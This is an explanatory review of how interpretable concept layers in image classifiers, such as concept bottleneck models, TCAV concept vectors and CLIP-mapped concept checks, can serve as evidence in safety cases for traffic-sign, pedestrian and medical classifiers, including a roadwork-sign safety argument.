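# Interpretable concept layers as safety case evidence for deployed vision classifiers

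## Safety cases and concept layers

A concept layer is a stage in an image classifier whose outputs are each meant to represent one feature that a person can name and check, such as a red border on a traffic sign or a bone spur on an X-ray. The classifier first scores these features, called concepts, and then uses the scores to decide what the image shows. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Anyone who wants to use an image classifier in a car or a clinic has to argue that it is safe, but an ordinary deep network provides little evidence beyond its test scores. A concept layer lets an assessor examine the concept scores as well. It is less clear whether the layer counts as safety evidence, and for which claims, and most work so far relies on benchmarks and prototypes rather than systems in use.

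### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from compliance to goals, in which the regulator sets the goal and the people who build and run the system work out how to meet it and argue that they have. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s. But a review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

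A system can be "acceptably safe" and still carry some risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that safety for road vehicles means the absence of unreasonable risk, so the safety argument is about the risk that remains. The argument also concerns hazards, which *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) defines as system states that might lead to an accident. When a classifier misreads a sign, its error can lead to a hazard, such as the car continuing at speed where it should have slowed.

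Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York. The reference text is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), and its examples fit together into a small tree:

- At the top stands a goal, GSN's word for a claim: "System is acceptably safe to operate."
- Below it, a strategy names the step of reasoning: "Argument over all hazards."
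- The strategy leads to one sub-claim per hazard: "Hazard 1 mitigated", "Hazard 2 mitigated".
- Each sub-claim ends in a solution, which is a pointer to evidence such as a test report.
- To the side hang the context (here, the list of hazards) and the assumptions, such as "All credible hazards have been identified."

By drawing the tree, the writer claims that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to make the top claim true. An assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves without support, and it applies to everything beneath the point where it is attached. A tidy diagram does not prove the top claim, as the standard makes clear. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, add that the meaning of GSN remains largely informal. Experts still have to judge, for instance, whether two supporting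 items are both necessary or either is enough.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The claim holds unless there is unexpected wind shear higher up, and that "unless" clause is the defeater.

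It matters whether a doubt targets the claim, the evidence, or the inference between them. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the example of a program whose makers claim it is acceptably reliable. Their evidence is that static analysis, which checks code without running it, found no coding errors. A critic might say that the code does contain such errors, which would contradict the claim (a rebutting defeater). Or the critic might say that the analysis skipped part of the code, so its report is weaker evidence than it seems (an undermining defeater). Or the critic might accept the report but point out that static analysis cannot find timing errors or mistakes in the requirements. In this last case, which Goodenough calls an undercutting defeater, the evidence is sound but the conclusion does not follow from it.

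Undercutting defeaters deserve the most attention with concept layers, because concept scores are easy to measure well but also easy to over-interpret. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns reviewers against the related mistake of attacking valid evidence when the fault lies in how someone has used it.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle doubts, or defeaters, about an assurance argument. While a doubt remains open, the part of the argument it points to counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, including the top one. If investigation refutes the doubt, the argument stands and the record of the exchange stays in the file. If investigation sustains it, the developers must either change the argument, and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant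 enough. Gohar and colleagues found that teams still handle defeaters ad hoc and document them poorly.

### Why evidence supports a claim and never "safety"

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a weakness in a trained model leads to a failure. Gaps in the training data, for example, leave the model with an insufficiency that certain inputs trigger, producing a wrong output. Unless later processing catches or compensates for that output, the system can take an unsafe action. Each piece of evidence bears on a particular step in this sequence.

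Burton's formal target is that, for every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A* about the setting, the output should satisfy a guarantee *G*. Nobody can check every input a car will meet, so the working condition is statistical, 1 − λ > AC, where λ is the measured share of qualifying inputs on which the guarantee fails and AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest acceptable success rate. The measurement is reliable only to the extent that the test inputs match what the car meets on the road.

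Four kinds of evidence inform the judgement: direct measurement of the failure rate, study of the model's weaknesses, measures that work during operation, and measures taken during design. Burton argues that none would typically be enough alone. Methods that look inside the model belong to the study of its weaknesses. Burton cautions that they may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, though they can raise confidence in other analyses. Developers must also argue that the property they measured correlates with the remaining dangerous failures.

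If a model names the shape of a sign correctly on 97 per cent of test images, that is evidence for a claim about shapes on those images. Arguing from that claim to "the car is acceptably safe" takes several more steps, and each is open to its own defeaters.

### The concept bottleneck model

Most of this work builds on the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an older idea and gave it a general form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor *g* maps an image *x* to *k* numbers, one for each concept, and the label predictor *f* maps those numbers to a class. The output is *f*(*g*(*x*)), and *f* receives only the output of *g*. Training requires images labelled with both concepts and a class. Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, where the output is a severity grade instead of a class, and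 bird photographs with 112 attributes for 200 species.

The design rests on the strong assumption that the concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the class. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*, meaning that the class *y* is independent of the image *x* given the concepts *c*. If two traffic signs differ only in a symbol missing from the concept list, no label predictor given correct concept values can tell them apart. Either accuracy falls, or the concept outputs start to carry information about the class that their names don't cover, a fault called concept leakage.

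Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

| Training | How *g* learns | How *f* learns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From images and true concept labels | From the true concept labels |
| Sequential | As in independent training | From the outputs of the finished *g* |
| Joint | Together with *f*, on the class error plus λ times the concept error | Together with *g*, on the same sum |

(This λ is a weight, unrelated to Burton's failure rate.) With λ close to zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and little keeps the concepts matched to their names. With a very large λ, it approaches sequential training. On the birds, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0 per cent for the independent model, 24.3 for the sequential and 19.9 for the joint, against 17.5 for a standard network without concepts. Joint training closes most of the gap because it can adjust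 the concepts to suit the task. For a safety assessor, the drawback is that this adjustment can also make the concepts match their names less closely. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

Developers also choose whether the label predictor receives hard concepts, which are 0 or 1, or soft concepts, which are scores or probabilities. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, train sequentially and threshold each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. Hard values are easy to read and to check against a rule, but they lose the difference between a confident "yes" and a marginal one. Soft values keep that difference but leave more room for leakage.

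The bottleneck also allows intervention, in which a person corrects a concept and the model recomputes the output. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can set that concept to its true value and read off the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by feeding in the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model that put too little weight on the concepts, substituting the true values made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the label predictor had learned to use those units for something other than the concepts they were named after. With soft concepts, someone also has to decide which score stands for "yes". For the birds, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores.

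An intervention shows how the model's output depends on a number inside the model, but not whether the feature itself causes the condition in the patient. Koh and colleagues also make this distinction.

Post-hoc concept analysis, by contrast, tests whether concepts can be detected in the internal activity of a classifier trained without them. Even if a concept is detected, the classifier's design doesn't force its decisions to depend on that concept.

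### Five claims that concept evidence might support

Costa de Araujo and colleagues start from a general GSN argument for machine learning components by Burton and Herd. Its top claim is that the system satisfies its allocated safety requirements within a defined context, and its sub-claims cover the specification, the data, the design, the demonstrated performance and the handling of errors in operation. Concept evidence could bear on several of these. It could also bear on two matters that people usually raise under the heading of explanation, namely what the model goes by and what humans can do about it. That gives five candidate claims:

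1. The specification is complete.
2. The model uses the intended features.
3. The model's performance is sufficient.
4. The system catches errors in operation.
5. People can oversee the model or investigate its failures.

The specification claim concerns what safety engineers call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification says. A class label such as "Roadwork" specifies very little. A list of concepts (white, triangular, a construction symbol) describes what the sign should look like, and an engineer can check whether two classes have the same list before anyone trains a model. However, this is evidence only about the specification, and it holds regardless of what the network later learns. The claim would fail if the list omitted a feature that matters on the road.

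The architecture supports only part of the intended-features claim. It guarantees that the label predictor uses only the concept outputs, but not that the output named "triangular" responds to triangles. High concept accuracy helps, but Koh and colleagues note that a skewed test set can hide the fact that a model has learned a spurious correlation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) found that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking.

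The performance claim doesn't need a concept layer, because developers can test the final output directly. Concepts can add detail about which mistakes lead to which wrong classes. This is useful because, as Burton points out, overall scores treat a missed pedestrian and a false alarm too much alike. The layer can also weaken the claim. In the bird results, every bottleneck model made more errors than the standard network.

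Concepts may be more useful for the operation claim. A runtime monitor, which checks the system while it is working, could flag a sign that the model reports as both round and triangular. Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists no operation-time measures for incorrect classification, so such a monitor could fill a gap. Burton judges any such measure by its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors of a given kind that it detects, and developers must argue this separately for each kind. The monitor would miss concepts that are wrong but consistent with each other.

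The oversight claim covers two activities. After a failure, Knab and colleagues argue, investigators can establish whether the concept predictor misread the image or the label predictor drew the wrong conclusion from correct concepts, which is not possible with an ordinary network. During operation, a person might notice a wrong concept and correct it, but the evidence for this is weaker. The corrections in the knee experiment came from stored labels, not from a radiologist at work, and Koh and colleagues say that more careful human studies are needed to show whether doctor and model together do better than either alone. Habli and colleagues also observe that people who do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decision are poorly placed to oversee it, and a clearer display of concepts does not change that.

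## Reading concepts out of a classifier that is already trained

A carmaker with a finished sign classifier may not want to rebuild it around a concept bottleneck, especially if the rebuilt model makes more errors, as every bottleneck model did on the bird photographs. Post-hoc concept analysis leaves the network unchanged, and finding the concepts in it gives an assessor some evidence that the model uses the intended features. That evidence is stronger if the analyst can also show that the network's decisions rely on the concepts.

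### A branch of the safety case for concepts

Car software needs requirements that engineers can formally verify, but deep networks for perception offer almost nothing to write such requirements about. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) proposed finding or enforcing human-readable concepts partway through the network. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), both at the automotive supplier Continental, included this idea in a GSN template for ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*.

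The template contains a goal that the probability of systematic faults in the network is low. Three sub-claims support it: the network performs safely on a representative test set, it is robust to small changes in the input, and "Correct concepts and relations are used". Schwalbe and Schels add the last one because they consider the space of possible images too complex for tests alone, so they also ask for evidence that the network's internal structure is sensible. For speed-limit signs, that means the network should detect digits and tell them apart. The branch divides as follows:

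- "NN uses essential concepts." The evidence comes from concept analysis, supplemented by pictures of what excites individual units and by maps of the image regions that influence the output.
- "NN applies sensible reasoning." This has two supports of its own:
  - "Domain knowledge included", which developers show by formal verification or by enforcing rules during training.
  - "Extracted rules sensible", which experts judge after software has extracted approximate rules from the network.

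Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated set. The rule has to be written in defined terms, and a network that maps pixels to class scores does not define terms such as "head" or "digit". Schwalbe and Schels propose using concepts to define them. Engineers would choose the concepts that matter for the task, build a formal language from them, and write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" or "pedestrian detection performance independent of clothing color". An automatic solver would then check the rules, and engineers would retrain the network to enforce any that failed. The same concepts could also mark where to split a large network into smaller modules, each with a human-readable interface and its own safety argument.

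Schwalbe and Schels tested only the first step of this plan, which is finding a concept in a trained network.

### From example pictures to a concept vector

The usual tool is the concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it together with a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For example, an analyst might use TCAV to test whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras.

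1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A few dozen can be enough; for one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept.
2. The network processes all of them, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer *l*. Each picture *x* becomes a list of numbers, *f*ₗ(*x*), which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped points from the random ones by a flat boundary.
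4. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

So far the analyst knows only that the layer contains information about stripes. The next step tests influence. Let *h*ₖ be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into a score for class *k*, here "zebra". The analyst nudges the activations of a zebra picture slightly in the direction *v* and observes whether the zebra score rises. In the limit of a tiny nudge this is the directional derivative

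*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "stripe" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. It ignores the size of *S*, so a concept whose influence is tiny but always positive still scores 1.0.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

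### Looking for a "3" on a speed-limit sign

Schwalbe and Schels trained an ordinary network on 15 classes from a German traffic sign dataset, with every image scaled to 48 by 48 pixels. It classified 98.2 per cent of images correctly. They then looked for the digits that appear on signs in the five speed-limit classes.

An earlier method tested one position of a layer's activation map at a time. That failed here because a single position covers too little of the sign to tell apart digits such as "3" and "5", whose lower halves look the same. Schwalbe and Schels instead used a window 3 positions wide and 4 high in the third convolutional layer, large enough to cover a whole digit. A small linear detector moved this window across the map and marked where it found the digit. They scored the overlap between the marked region and the true digit as the area the two share divided by the total area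 they cover. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

The detector's own training turned out to matter a great deal. These are mean overlaps for the digit "3" over ten runs, by the loss (the error measure that training minimises) and by whether the detector had first practised on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit:

| Loss | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
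|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The variance between runs stayed below 0.004, so chance does not explain the difference in scores. The sign classifier stayed the same, and only the search for the concept changed. An assessor who saw only the score of 0.094 might wrongly conclude that the network had no usable representation of a "3", which the score of 0.473 shows it had. A low score is therefore open to an undercutting defeater, because the search may be at fault even if the measurement is sound.

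The high score is not very reassuring either. Even the best detector overlapped the digit by less than half, although part of the mismatch comes from the scoring, which enlarges coarse marks to estimate the digit's area. The signs were also so uniform that Schwalbe and Schels could label the digits by their fixed position, which would not work for pedestrians.

### A readable concept may go unused

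The claim in the template says that the network *uses* the correct concepts. The overlap score shows only that a detector can read them.

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) use an extreme case to explain why analysts restrict themselves to linear detectors. If people can see a concept in a photograph, the photograph contains the information needed to detect it. A "network" that copied the photograph unchanged would contain the same information, and a powerful enough detector could read the concept from the copy. A linear detector can pick up only what the network has already laid out in a simple form.

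The restriction helps, but a concept can still be fully readable from a layer without affecting the class score. A layer may separate striped from plain pictures perfectly while the later layers don't use the direction *v* that separates them. The gradient is then at right angles to *v*, so *S* = 0. Schwalbe and Schels mention the directional derivative as a way to measure a concept's contribution, but they did not compute it for the digits. Their result is therefore evidence only about whether the concept is present, not whether the classifier uses it.

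Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect what a network uses, in a setting where they could approximate the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of these pictures in which the captions were wrong at different rates. A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions showed which it had relied on. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but they differed for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed these results in both classes. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, they picked the more important feature only 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

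Concept evidence can also count against a model. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found that a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade strongly influenced its decisions about grade 1. The same network often graded mild cases as moderate. A safety case could use such a finding as a sustained defeater, and the finding also gives a fairly clear hint of what to repair.

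The derivative describes only the effect of a very small change at one layer, so a positive value does not show that the network needed the concept or that the concept alone would have been enough.

### What makes concept vectors unstable

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, identified three properties of concept vectors that can mislead someone who takes a TCAV score at face value. First, vectors can be inconsistent across layers. Vectors for the same concept at two layers generally affect the output differently, so a score describes one layer rather than the whole model. Second, vectors can be entangled. If the striped examples tend to be red, the "striped" vector may also encode red, and its score then mixes the influence of both. Third, a vector may depend on position and represent "stripes on the right" when the analyst meant stripes anywhere.

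Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a published use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable and that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant. They recommend building vectors at several layers, checking that related concepts relate as expected, and plotting where in the image a vector responds. They do not advise giving up the method. A vector deliberately tied to one side of the image can reveal whether a classifier treats a feature differently depending on its position, which is useful to know when the classifier processes images from a car's camera.

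Background bias is a more direct concern for driving. Photographs of wild animals usually have vegetation in the background and rarely a road. A concept detector trained on them may learn the vegetation along with the animal, so it may score well in tests but miss an animal on the road. Schwalbe and colleagues tested for this bias across more than 50 concepts and seven network designs by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. They found frequent background bias, including weaker performance on road scenes.

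Their method also helps locate the cause. If a detector trained on randomised backgrounds works well on roads, the bias came from the concept photographs. If it still does badly there, the network's own representation may be at fault, which would be a problem with the product and not just the detector. Even a single round of background replacement gave useful results, so developers have little reason to report concept scores without this check.

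### Specifications in words, checked through CLIP

Collecting labelled pictures for every concept is slow. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to represent concepts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption are close together in a shared space. The vector for "metallic" is the average of the text encodings of sentences such as "a photo of a metallic object".

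They also designed a small language, Con_spec, for writing requirements. It has two basic statements, which the usual "and", "or" and "not" can combine:

- *predict*(*c*): the classifier assigns the image to class *c*.
- *con*₁ > *con*₂: the first concept is more strongly present in the image than the second.

One specification, *predict*(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears, requires that whenever the model predicts "truck", its internal representation is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Because the specification compares two concepts, the engineer doesn't have to decide what score counts as "has wheels".

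Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image network, on RIVAL10, a benchmark with ten classes such as truck, car, cat and deer. The network reached 96.73 per cent accuracy. Its internal space differs from CLIP's, so they fitted a map from its space to CLIP's. The map converts the network's internal vector for an image, *w*, into *z* = *Mw* + *d*, where *M* and *d* minimise the average squared distance between *z* and CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images the map accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variance.

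With the map in place, the check becomes surprisingly simple. CLIP measures the presence of a concept by the cosine of the angle between *z* and the concept's vector *q*. To compare two concepts for one image, the length of *z* cancels on both sides, and "wheels > ears" reduces to

*z* · (*q*₁/‖*q*₁‖ − *q*₂/‖*q*₂‖) > 0.

This is linear in *z*, and therefore in *w*. The last stage of ResNet18, which turns *w* into class scores, is also linear, so a solver can search for a counterexample, which is a vector *w* that the model classifies as a truck even though "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If none exists in the chosen region, the specification holds there. Each search took at most a few seconds.

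How useful a proof is depends on the region it covers. Mangal and colleagues used boxes in the internal space as regions, each bounded by the lowest and highest value of each coordinate over a set of images. They tried one box around all images classified as trucks, one around the correctly classified trucks, and 11 smaller boxes around groups of truck images that produced similar patterns of neuron activity. They tested only comparisons that already held for over 95 per cent of training images. Violations shrank as the boxes got tighter, and each small box satisfied a different set of specifications. Three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied all the specifications, but each contained only one valid input. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

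A violation does not necessarily indicate a fault, because a box also contains combinations of values that no real photograph would produce. Nobody yet knows how to describe only the realistic images mathematically.

A successful proof shows that the mapped vector lies closer to CLIP's direction for "wheels" than to its direction for "ears". It does not show that those directions match what people mean by wheels and ears, so Mangal and colleagues assess that statistically. For trucks, the expected comparisons held at high rates on test images, except those involving "text". They accept that the verification is sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation, and they would not attempt it for concepts that CLIP represents badly.

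In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, while ResNet18 called it a ship. CLIP's classifier also returned "ship" when given ResNet18's internal vector through the map. But the two spaces do not align perfectly, so a safety case would have to list the quality of both CLIP's concepts and the map as assumptions of the proof.

### Debugging, monitoring and erasing

Later work has mostly used the link to CLIP to find errors rather than to prove their absence. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examined the same classifier's 163 errors on the test set. CLIP classified 145 of those images correctly, so it could serve as a reference for them. In 61 cases the fault appeared to lie in the encoder, the part that builds the internal representation. In the other 84 the representation seemed adequate, but the final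 layer misclassified it. This division resembles the one between concept predictor and label predictor in a CBM, but it depends on CLIP and the map.

Hu and colleagues also built a runtime monitor. It checks a new image's pattern of concept comparisons against stored patterns from correct and incorrect classifications, and flags the image if its pattern is more like the incorrect ones. They report roughly 80 per cent detection accuracy in their introduction. In the detailed results for ordinary misclassifications, the share of errors caught ranges from 50 to 100 per cent across the ten classes, but the total is 16.3 per cent. A pooled rate cannot be lower than every rate that goes into it, so these figures can't all describe the same calculation. The test also included only about 40 of the 163 misclassified images. An assessor could not take a diagnostic coverage figure from these results.

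In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) address more directly the difference between concepts that can be read out of a network and concepts the network uses. They erase concepts from the internal representation and run the rest of the network on what remains. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased, and they call it necessary if erasing the set changes the prediction. Their algorithms search for the smallest such sets, so they can find cases where no single concept matters but two together do.

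Across image and satellite benchmarks, ten or fewer of these explanations usually covered every image showing a given behaviour. But many were only partly plausible because they mixed relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. One common explanation for correctly recognised ships combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. Such a result could come from a spurious correlation in the classifier or from the tool itself. Canizales and colleagues suggest that one network's explanations may have had poor plausibility because the network was poorly mapped to CLIP. Erasing one concept can also disturb others, and the fast search relies on the assumption that restoring a concept never changes a correct prediction, which they support empirically but do not prove.

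Two other papers use similar maps for testing. *CAFD* (2026) uses them to detect faults, and *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) uses them to choose inputs that will improve a network. *CAFD* takes its concepts from Visual Genome, a large general database of labelled scenes. That saves effort, but a safety case would still need a domain expert to say which concepts matter for the hazard.

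### From digits to pedestrians

Schwalbe and Schels had named pedestrian detection as their next goal. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) applied the approach to two off-the-shelf object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They focused on the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person". The detectors detect people but not body parts, so they attached small linear models to the internal layers to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. If these models find a leg where the detector finds no person, the detector may have missed a pedestrian.

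The scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the rule uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In one version, a body-part score *a* and a person score *b* give the rule a truth value of 1 − *a* + *ab*. If a pixel scores 0.9 for "leg" and 0.1 for "person", the truth value is 0.19. The monitor's alarm level is 1 minus the truth value, or 0.81, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

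The concepts were hard to find, and their overlap with the true body parts ranged from 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN to 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet. The rule still helped detect missed people. Given one image with a substantial miss and one without, the monitor ranked the faulty one higher about 70 per cent of the time for EfficientDet and 63 per cent for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On EfficientDet, a sensitive setting caught at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, and about 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. With a strict setting, 95 per cent of alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only around a tenth of the faulty images. The monitor would need to be far more accurate for a car to brake at every alarm, but a developer could already use the sensitive setting to choose images for inspection. Inspecting the worst cases showed, for instance, that EfficientDet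 could miss people whose faces were only slightly hidden.

The researchers also tried the rule "A person should have a body part" to find the opposite error, detections of people who are not there. The rule worked well on larger detections but poorly on very small ones.

These results support a claim about catching errors during operation, but each rule covers only one kind of error. The heads-and-limbs rule raises no alarm when the body-part models also fail to respond, because there is then no leg or arm to assign to anybody. Both readings come from the same network, so darkness or an unusual posture could make both fail at once. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules about typical anatomy carry human bias and could lead to unfair safety guarantees. A monitor that relies on finding certain limbs may protect some people less well than others.

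Relying on still images is a further limitation. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that research on concepts has largely neglected movement and other sensors, which a car needs to tell a pedestrian from an advertisement on the side of a truck. The person in the advertisement has a head and legs in the right places, so a detector that reports a pedestrian there satisfies both rules.

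## A safety argument for a roadwork sign classifier

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the label predictor receives only the concept outputs, so there is no need to show afterwards that the decision depends on them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues built a safety argument on this property. Their example is a construction zone assistant for motorway driving, which includes a traffic sign classifier. When the classifier reports a Roadwork sign, the system prompts the driver to take back control. If the classifier misses the sign, the system may not prompt the driver, and the car may enter the roadworks under automated control.

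They describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first use of concept-based models to strengthen a safety argument. The claim holds in a narrow sense. Schwalbe and Schels had put concepts into a GSN template four years earlier, but they looked for the concepts in an already trained network. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem et al., 2024), published some months before the roadwork study, proposes building sign classifiers from concepts for safety reasons but does not include a safety case.

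### The argument underneath

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, drew up the GSN tree that the study builds on. Its top goal, G1, is that the system meets its safety requirements. The tree assumes certain things about the inputs and the surrounding system, and it leaves hardware faults to a separate argument. The strategy is to argue that developers have identified the system's weaknesses and then reduced or compensated for them. Five goals support it, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues claim a contribution to four:

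| Goal | What the developers must show | Claimed contribution of the CBM |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | They have dealt with gaps in the specification | Concepts describe each sign in terms people understand |
| G3 | The training and test data are sufficient | None listed |
| G4 | The design deals with weaknesses in performance | A layer that people can inspect, and a place to enforce rules |
| G5 | The trained model meets its safety requirements | Extra requirements for individual concepts |
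| G6 | The system detects and mitigates errors in operation | The same rules, applied while the car drives |

The rules appear under both G4 and G6. They state, for example, that a sign has exactly one shape. The study shows that a rule can catch an error but gives no figure for diagnostic coverage.

G3 has no entry, although Costa de Araujo and colleagues say in their discussion that concept labels help developers check how well a dataset covers the possible signs. The labels also create new work under this goal, because Burton and Herd require a dataset's labels to be sufficiently accurate, and that requirement would extend to 43 concept labels for every image.

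### What a list of concepts specifies

The claim under G2 concerns the semantic gap, which Burton and Herd attribute to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to a machine that lacks their understanding of context.

An ordinary classifier's specification of a Roadwork sign is in effect the set of training images with that label. The concept list adds a description that an engineer can read and object to.

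The study uses "semantic gap" in two senses. In the main text, it means the difference between intentions and specification, which a better description can narrow. In the abstract, it means the difference between the behaviour the class labels specify and the behaviour the network has learnt. A description alone cannot narrow this second difference, so developers also need evidence that the concept outputs respond to the features they are named after.

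The study claims that concepts have the "ability to fully specify high-dimensional images", which is too strong. The concept list describes a sign as designed and has no terms for glare, snow, dirt or a branch across half the sign, all of which affect what a camera records. Burton and Herd propose three kinds of evidence that developers have defined the inputs well enough. A concept list is evidence of only the first kind, standard vocabularies for describing scenes. The other two are known triggering conditions (circumstances that expose a weakness in the model) and observations that confirm the definition.

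A concept list can also leave out part of the sign's design. Heidemann and colleagues' first list did not record whether a triangle points up or down, which is one of the differences between a Yield sign and a warning sign. They found the omission by comparing the lists for different classes, before training any concept detector. This comparison has a practical benefit for G2 that doesn't depend on how well a network later learns the concepts.

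### Six requirements for one sign

The study starts from a single safety requirement, SR1: "Roadwork signs shall be detected." Developers of an ordinary network can refine it into two measurable requirements, and the concept layer allows four more. In each case, the measured value must reach a threshold θ between 0 and 1.

| Requirement | Measured value | Needs a concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| SR1.1 | Recall of the class Roadwork | No |
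| SR1.2 | Precision of the class Roadwork | No |
| SR1.3 | Recall of "main colour: white" on Roadwork signs | Yes |
| SR1.4 | Recall of "border colour: red" on Roadwork signs | Yes |
| SR1.5 | Recall of "shape: triangular" on Roadwork signs | Yes |
| SR1.6 | Recall of "symbol: construction site" on Roadwork signs | Yes |

Recall is the share of real instances that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Costa de Araujo and colleagues prioritize recall because missing a Roadwork sign is the dangerous error. They do not set any of the thresholds. Burton and Herd want developers to derive each threshold from the system's acceptance criteria, so an important part of the argument is still missing.

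Whoever sets the thresholds must consider the four concepts together. Suppose each has a recall of 99 per cent on Roadwork signs. The model then gets all four concepts right on 99 per cent of the signs if the errors all fall on the same signs, but on only 96 per cent if they fall on different ones.

Recall on Roadwork signs also cannot be used to detect a stuck output. A concept predictor that reported "triangular" for every image would score 100 per cent on SR1.5. Costa de Araujo and colleagues note that developers can also apply the other measures to concepts and check that the predictor reports no number for a Roadwork sign. Those checks would expose a stuck output, but the six requirements do not include them.

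The measurements are uncertain. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found experimentally that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance, and they propose estimating probable bounds instead. Those bounds would be wide for some concepts. Heidemann and colleagues count only 60 test images in the same benchmark with the left-hand curve symbol, so each one missed lowers recall for that symbol by 1.7 percentage points.

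### Fifty training runs

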